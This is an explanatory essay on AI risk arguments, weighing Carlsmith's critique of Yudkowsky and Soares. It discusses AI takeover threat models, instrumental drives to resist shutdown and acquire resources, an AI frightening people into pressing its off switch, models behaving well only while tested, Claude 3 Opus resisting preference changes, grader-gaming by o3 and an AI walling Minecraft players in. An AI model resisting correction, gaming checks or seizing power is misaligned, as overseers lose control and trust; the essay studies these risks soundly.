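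The ratio also depends on what you already know about the AI's training. Suppose that half of the 200 AIs learned from human text. Of those, 95 per cent think like humans and 60 per cent have humanlike goals. Of the rest, 10 per cent think like humans and 10 per cent have humanlike goals. Suppose also that, among AIs with the same kind of training, those that think like humans are just as likely to have humanlike goals as those that don't.

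| What the observer knows about the training | Confidence in humanlike goals before seeing the thinking | Confidence after seeing humanlike thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 55% |
| The AI learned from human text | 60% | 60% |

Training on human text makes an AI more likely to think like a human and to have humanlike goals. Humanlike thinking is therefore strong evidence of humanlike goals to an observer who doesn't know how the AI was trained, because it suggests that the AI probably learned from human text. Once the observer knows that it did, the humanlike thinking doesn't make humanlike goals any more likely.

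With today's language models, everyone is in the second observer's position. Anthropic describes humanlike behaviour as the default result of training on human text, and says it would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. If so, a new model that reasons in recognisable ways is hardly surprising. Carlsmith's argument from early concepts may still be a good reason to expect humanlike goals, but it rests mostly on facts about how developers train the model. Someone who accepted the argument and then became more confident because the model sounded human would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

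The double counting gets worse as observations accumulate. A model may tell jokes, describe frustration, make excuses and talk about "our ancestors". If all such behaviours come from learning to write as people write, each one after the first adds almost no evidence. Treating ten of them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, would then wrongly raise your confidence from 50 to about 85 per cent.

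Some influences vary even among models trained on human text, and these could make a model's thinking informative about its goals again. Post-training is the obvious example, since Binz and colleagues found that it makes models less like people. Suppose post-training leaves most of what the models learned in pretraining intact in half of them, and overwrites much of it in the rest. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the intact half think like humans and 80 per cent have humanlike goals, while in the overwritten half 50 per cent think like humans and 40 per cent have humanlike goals. A model that thinks like a human is then more likely to belong to the intact half, which raises the probability that it has humanlike goals from 60 to about 66 per cent.

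The increase is small, and would be smaller if post-training often changed a model's goals without changing how it thinks. There are signs that it can do this. Copies of o3 reasoned in readable English about what a grader wanted, and emergently misaligned models remain fluent and coherent. For now, the first pair of figures, 95 and 80 per cent, seems closer to the truth for language models than the second. We can learn more about a model's goals by changing what it stands to gain and observing what it does than by judging how human it sounds.

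Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count its absence as evidence that alignment is easy. Bayes' rule supports his complaint, because if one result should lower your confidence, the opposite result must raise it. But the two changes can differ in size. With the first pair of figures, 25 of the 200 AIs do not think like humans, and only 5 of those have humanlike goals. Learning that an AI thinks like a human would raise your confidence that it has humanlike goals by 4 percentage points, while learning that it does not would lower it by 30.

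## Which of the two claims the case for danger needs

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would wipe out humanity. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously but thinks the argument has gaps, restates it in four steps:

1. AIs that companies build with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange, alien drives, which happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
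2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to get what it wants most, because it will be able to take over the world.
4. Therefore, if people build a superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and make the world worthless.

Steps 1 and 2 use the goal claim, and step 3 is about capability. None of the steps uses the cognition claim. A superintelligent pebble-sorter would think much like people do and might still turn the Earth into heaps of pebbles. Another AI might search for a world people would love, using a process no one could read, and it would not fit step 2.

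Carlsmith's terms can obscure which claim the case for danger needs. By "human-like" motivations he means ones built from human concepts, even if no person has them, so he counts a genuine paperclip maximiser as human-like. An alien motive in his sense involves unfamiliar concepts, which are the subject of the cognition claim. But step 2 depends on what the AI wants, and a world full of paperclips would be just as bad even though "paperclip" is a human concept.

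Yudkowsky and Soares do use strange thinking as evidence for step 1. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the book's online supplement, they treat bizarre drives as a special case of "strikingly inhuman psychologies". Their examples include chatbot conversations that turn into gibberish, and bad prose by GPT-5 that other models rate as delightful. These examples are signs of odd thinking, but they don't show what a model is trying to achieve.

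Another of their examples could support either claim. ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions, although, when asked, it says that doing so is harmful. Perhaps it loses track of this six hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of thinking. Or perhaps it is pursuing something other than the user's welfare, such as some kind of satisfaction or an upbeat tone in the replies. Only the second explanation supports step 1. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a mixture of motives too peculiar for anyone to guess, but admit that they are speculating.

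### Two machines and an off switch

The argument also needs a reason for the AI to want to take over, and instrumental convergence provides one. Bostrom called an aim convergent if achieving it would help agents across a wide range of final goals and situations. Staying in existence is the simplest example.

Suppose one AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and another wants to save people from malaria. Engineers plan to switch both off on Friday. If the pi AI stays on, it will calculate ten trillion more digits, and otherwise nobody will calculate any. If the malaria AI stays on, it will save a million lives, while the simpler program due to replace it would save 200,000. Each AI can expect more of what it wants if it is still running on Saturday, even though neither fears death or values its own existence.

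The malaria AI might not resist, though, because an attempt could fail and the engineers might then cancel the whole malaria programme. It would do better to resist only if its chance of success were above 20 per cent, since 20 per cent of a million is 200,000. The pi machine has nothing to lose, so it would try however low its chance of success.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect how an AI would weigh its reasons for and against seizing power. Whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants power, how content it is without it, how much it objects to the methods it would have to use, and how much it wants to avoid failing. If taking over were effortless, even a slight interest in power might be enough. It is reasonable to assume that takeover would be effortless for a vastly superior AI, but not for the less capable ones that people will build first.

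Other convergent aims include acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's goals unchanged. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that protects its goals to a person who refuses a pill that would make them want to murder.

Resources are useful even for modest goals. Bostrom pointed out that an AI that cared only about its home planet could use matter from the rest of the universe to build defences, or computers to help it plan. Humans are also made of usable matter, and they might try to switch the AI off. An AI could therefore have a reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them.

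None of these reasons requires an alien mind. A founder who wants her company to last forever has reasons to seek money, allies and influence over anyone who could close it down. A ruler who wants his country never to be invaded again has similar reasons, and may decide to conquer the neighbours. An AI with either ambition and enough power could be very dangerous, even if it thought exactly like the founder or the ruler.

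Carlsmith goes further, arguing that even an AI with perfect human values for the long term would probably take over if it could do so easily, because it probably wouldn't expect quarrelling, fallible humans to create the best possible future. The resulting future might be wonderful, but people would no longer control it. The goal claim therefore matters more for what an AI would do with power than for whether it would seek it.

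But the AI needs a goal that extends far enough into the future for power to be useful. An AI that only wants to finish a translation this afternoon would gain little by seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that an AI might not have so many preferences, and that the others might outweigh the insatiable one. He is more worried that companies will deliberately give AIs long-term goals, because customers want results that take years. Even so, customers would seem to have little reason to pay for an AI that cared about distant galaxies.

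### Nearly right goals

Step 2 comes from Yudkowsky's older argument that human value is fragile: if an AI's goals left out just one of several things that matter to people, the future it created could be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith discusses some of Yudkowsky's examples in *An even deeper atheism*. If the goals left out our dislike of boredom, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. If they left out our wish for contact with reality, everybody might live in a machine that supplied pleasant illusions.

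A small calculation shows how a nearly correct goal could go so wrong. An AI has ten units of effort to divide between pleasure, *p*, and variety, *v*. People need both, so the result is worth *p* × *v* to them, but the AI tries to maximise 0.51*p* + 0.49*v*. When it goes from 2 units of pleasure and 3 of variety to 4 of each, the worth to people rises from 6 to 16 and its own score rises from 2.49 to 4, so its goal appears to match theirs. But once it is using all ten units, each one it moves from variety to pleasure adds 0.02 to its score, so it ends up with ten units of pleasure and no variety. That is worth nothing to people, while an even split would have been worth 25.

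Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?* that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system will often set the variables its goal leaves out to extreme values.

How much this matters depends on how the things people value combine. If the worth to people were *p* + *v*, ten units of pleasure would be as good as any other division of the ten. Carlsmith complains that nobody has worked out rigorously when a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, though he accepts a broad version of the claim for the sake of argument. One exception he mentions is an AI that cares even a little about what others value, which might leave them something worth having. But he sympathises with the worry that this sort of niceness is also hard to get right.

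The argument sets no obvious limit on how small the difference in goals can be, so it may also apply between people. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with pleasant illusions or endlessly repeated bliss. He also compares utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible with those who care only about preventing suffering. Both groups would give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would make you distrust even your own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love.

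Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But then something must keep small differences between people from being disastrous, and it might do the same for some AIs. One suggestion is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, which he regards as convenient and undefended. Another is that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large a difference would be disastrous.

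*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson's (2025) review of the book, raises a similar problem about future generations. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider changes in the values of human descendants unimportant, perhaps because they think culture matters much less than DNA.

Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility argument, because current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects AIs to have goals that look roughly right in training but would be best satisfied by something very different from what the developers intended. This makes the book less vulnerable to the comparison between humans, but it depends more on the goal claim. If an AI's goals were close to human ones, step 2 would need the fragility argument.

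### Refusing harmful options

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives, but he denies that this is enough for disaster. Yudkowsky distinguishes between a sovereign AI and a corrigible one. A sovereign AI would have goals so good that people could safely let it run the future with no way to correct it. A corrigible AI would have imperfect goals but would still let people correct it or switch it off. Value fragility makes it very hard to build a good sovereign. But Carlsmith, who has joined Anthropic since writing his essay, argues that nobody should try to build one yet. In a December 2025 talk, he added that he wouldn't feel great about a human with that much power either.

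He thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI has to reject certain actions, whatever their results. An honest person refuses to lie today even if her honesty will somehow lead her to tell five lies next week. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies told, whether by her or by anyone else. In the same way, an AI could work hard to make its owner money but refuse to disable its off switch, even if disabling it would earn more.

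Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers, which don't see as people do. A faint pattern of static can make one label a gorilla as a school bus, but they usually recognise cats even in photographs quite unlike those in their training. An AI might likewise be motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some strange cases. It could still refuse to deceive people in the cases that matter. Two people may also disagree about whether an odd, hypothetical statement is a lie and both be trustworthy.

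Recognising a cat is easier than creating the most catlike image possible, because a search for the extreme will exploit any flaw in the concept. Carlsmith thinks long-term goals resemble the search, while refusals resemble recognition and so tolerate more error. Yudkowsky argued that a small error in an AI's values would probably lead to catastrophe, but Carlsmith has not seen anyone argue the same about an AI's refusals. He agrees that an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than one that sorts photographs.

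### Ways round a refusal

An AI will refuse an action only if it recognises the action as forbidden. If it won't lie, it might gain control of a company by telling the truth selectively, or build a second AI to lie for it. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because an AI that cannot take one harmful route may take the most similar one still open. This doesn't depend on alien motives either. Carlsmith notes that if there were enough routes to power, an AI with impeccable human scruples could find one that respected them all. An absolute rule could create a different problem, since an AI might become so anxious to avoid lying that it was no use for anything else.

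An audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that image classifiers don't search for ways to achieve something, while more capable AIs might search extensively. Suppose an AI's refusals miss one harmful action in a million. If it considers ten such actions, it will almost certainly reject them all, but if it considers a billion, it will find about a thousand that its refusals miss, and it may prefer those because they work so well. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good reason to worry. He hopes that refusals will hold up better than goals, because the AI would use them to rule actions out rather than to search for the most honest action possible.

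Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that refusals can survive in a very capable AI. Solving hard problems requires finding plans that nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and they argue that the same kind of thinking will find a way past the programmers' restrictions whenever these get in the way. Making an exception for restrictions would mean asking the AI to suspend its best problem-solving abilities at particular moments. Training may also produce only a brittle imitation of obedience that fails once the AI becomes more capable. They conclude that any attempt to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably undermine at least one of the two.

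They base some of their confidence on a puzzle that MIRI worked on for years, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints from the book's supplement. The aim was to design an AI that follows instructions until somebody presses a button, then shuts itself down. An AI that cares only about following instructions has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, or to delete the part of its program that responds to it. Scoring the AI on following instructions if nobody has pressed the button, and on shutting down cleanly if somebody has, doesn't solve the problem. If the AI expects 8 points for following instructions and 5 for shutting down, it will still try to keep people from pressing the button. If a setback then reduces the 8 to 3, it will want someone to press the button, and may frighten people into doing so. Making the two scores equal works only until the AI's prospects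 change again.

Participants in MIRI's workshops, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, found no good solution to the puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares admit the world has put little effort into it, but they expect real AIs to be harder to correct than these simple models.

Carlsmith objects that the puzzle assumes an agent that always tries to maximise one consistent score. The person who won't lie today even to prevent five lies later is not such an agent, yet she can be very capable. One commenter on his essay replied that people keep to their principles largely because they care about what sort of person they are. An AI trained mainly to get results might have the principles without the self-image that makes people keep them. If so, an unfamiliar psychology could make refusals less reliable, and the danger would depend more on the cognition claim than the four steps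 imply.

The evidence from existing models is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as they had long predicted AIs would. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* answered that, according to a later study, equally capable models often don't behave this way, so intelligence alone can't explain the resistance. Another replied that when models recognise that they are being tested, their behaviour reveals little about what they would do otherwise.

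That is a serious problem for any plan based on testing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of your town. He may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, but that reveals little about what he would do with an army. Developers likewise have to test an AI before it can overpower them, and rely on the results once it can. The book's supplement adds that a superintelligence would constantly face choices unlike any in its training, because it would have options nobody had had before.

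Carlsmith thinks that developers might be able to make this step smaller. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no chance of doing serious harm, test it thoroughly, and then give it more freedom without making it more capable. In his talk he compared this to how you would treat a copy of a human brain running on a computer. You would get to know the copy before trusting it with anything important, and you wouldn't give it an untested intelligence drug on its first day in the job. The plan requires competing companies to be patient, and it fails if the AI is deliberately behaving well until it gets its freedom. Carlsmith still considers it extremely frightening to depend on superintelligent AIs with alien motives.

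### When people cannot follow the thinking

An AI that thinks in an alien way causes problems even if its goals are good, because people can't predict what it will do by imagining themselves in its place. Knowing the AI's goal helps only a little. Bostrom pointed out that even when we can predict that a superintelligence will seek resources, we may not be able to predict how it will get them, because it could use methods that would never occur to us.

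If an AI fought malaria using an unreadable search, a doctor checking its purchases could not tell which were mistakes. She might approve them all because the AI had usually been right, or block a brilliant plan because it looked absurd.

Unfamiliar concepts can also turn a good intention into a harmful action. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an anecdote in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the building game *Minecraft*, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats. Protecting people is a very human goal, but few people would think this achieved it.

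New situations make the problem worse. If an AI has the human concept of honesty, people can guess how it will treat a bluff at poker or a surprise party. If it has schmonesty instead, they may have to test each case, and they may not think of the cases where the two concepts differ. Nobody relying on their own eyesight would have thought to check whether a little static could make an AI mistake a gorilla for a school bus. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, but points out that the AI thinking as humans do is only one possible reason for confidence. Researchers can also train an AI in one set of situations, see how it behaves in others, and learn which changes cause trouble. They would have to do much more of this if they could not imagine making the AI's mistakes themselves.
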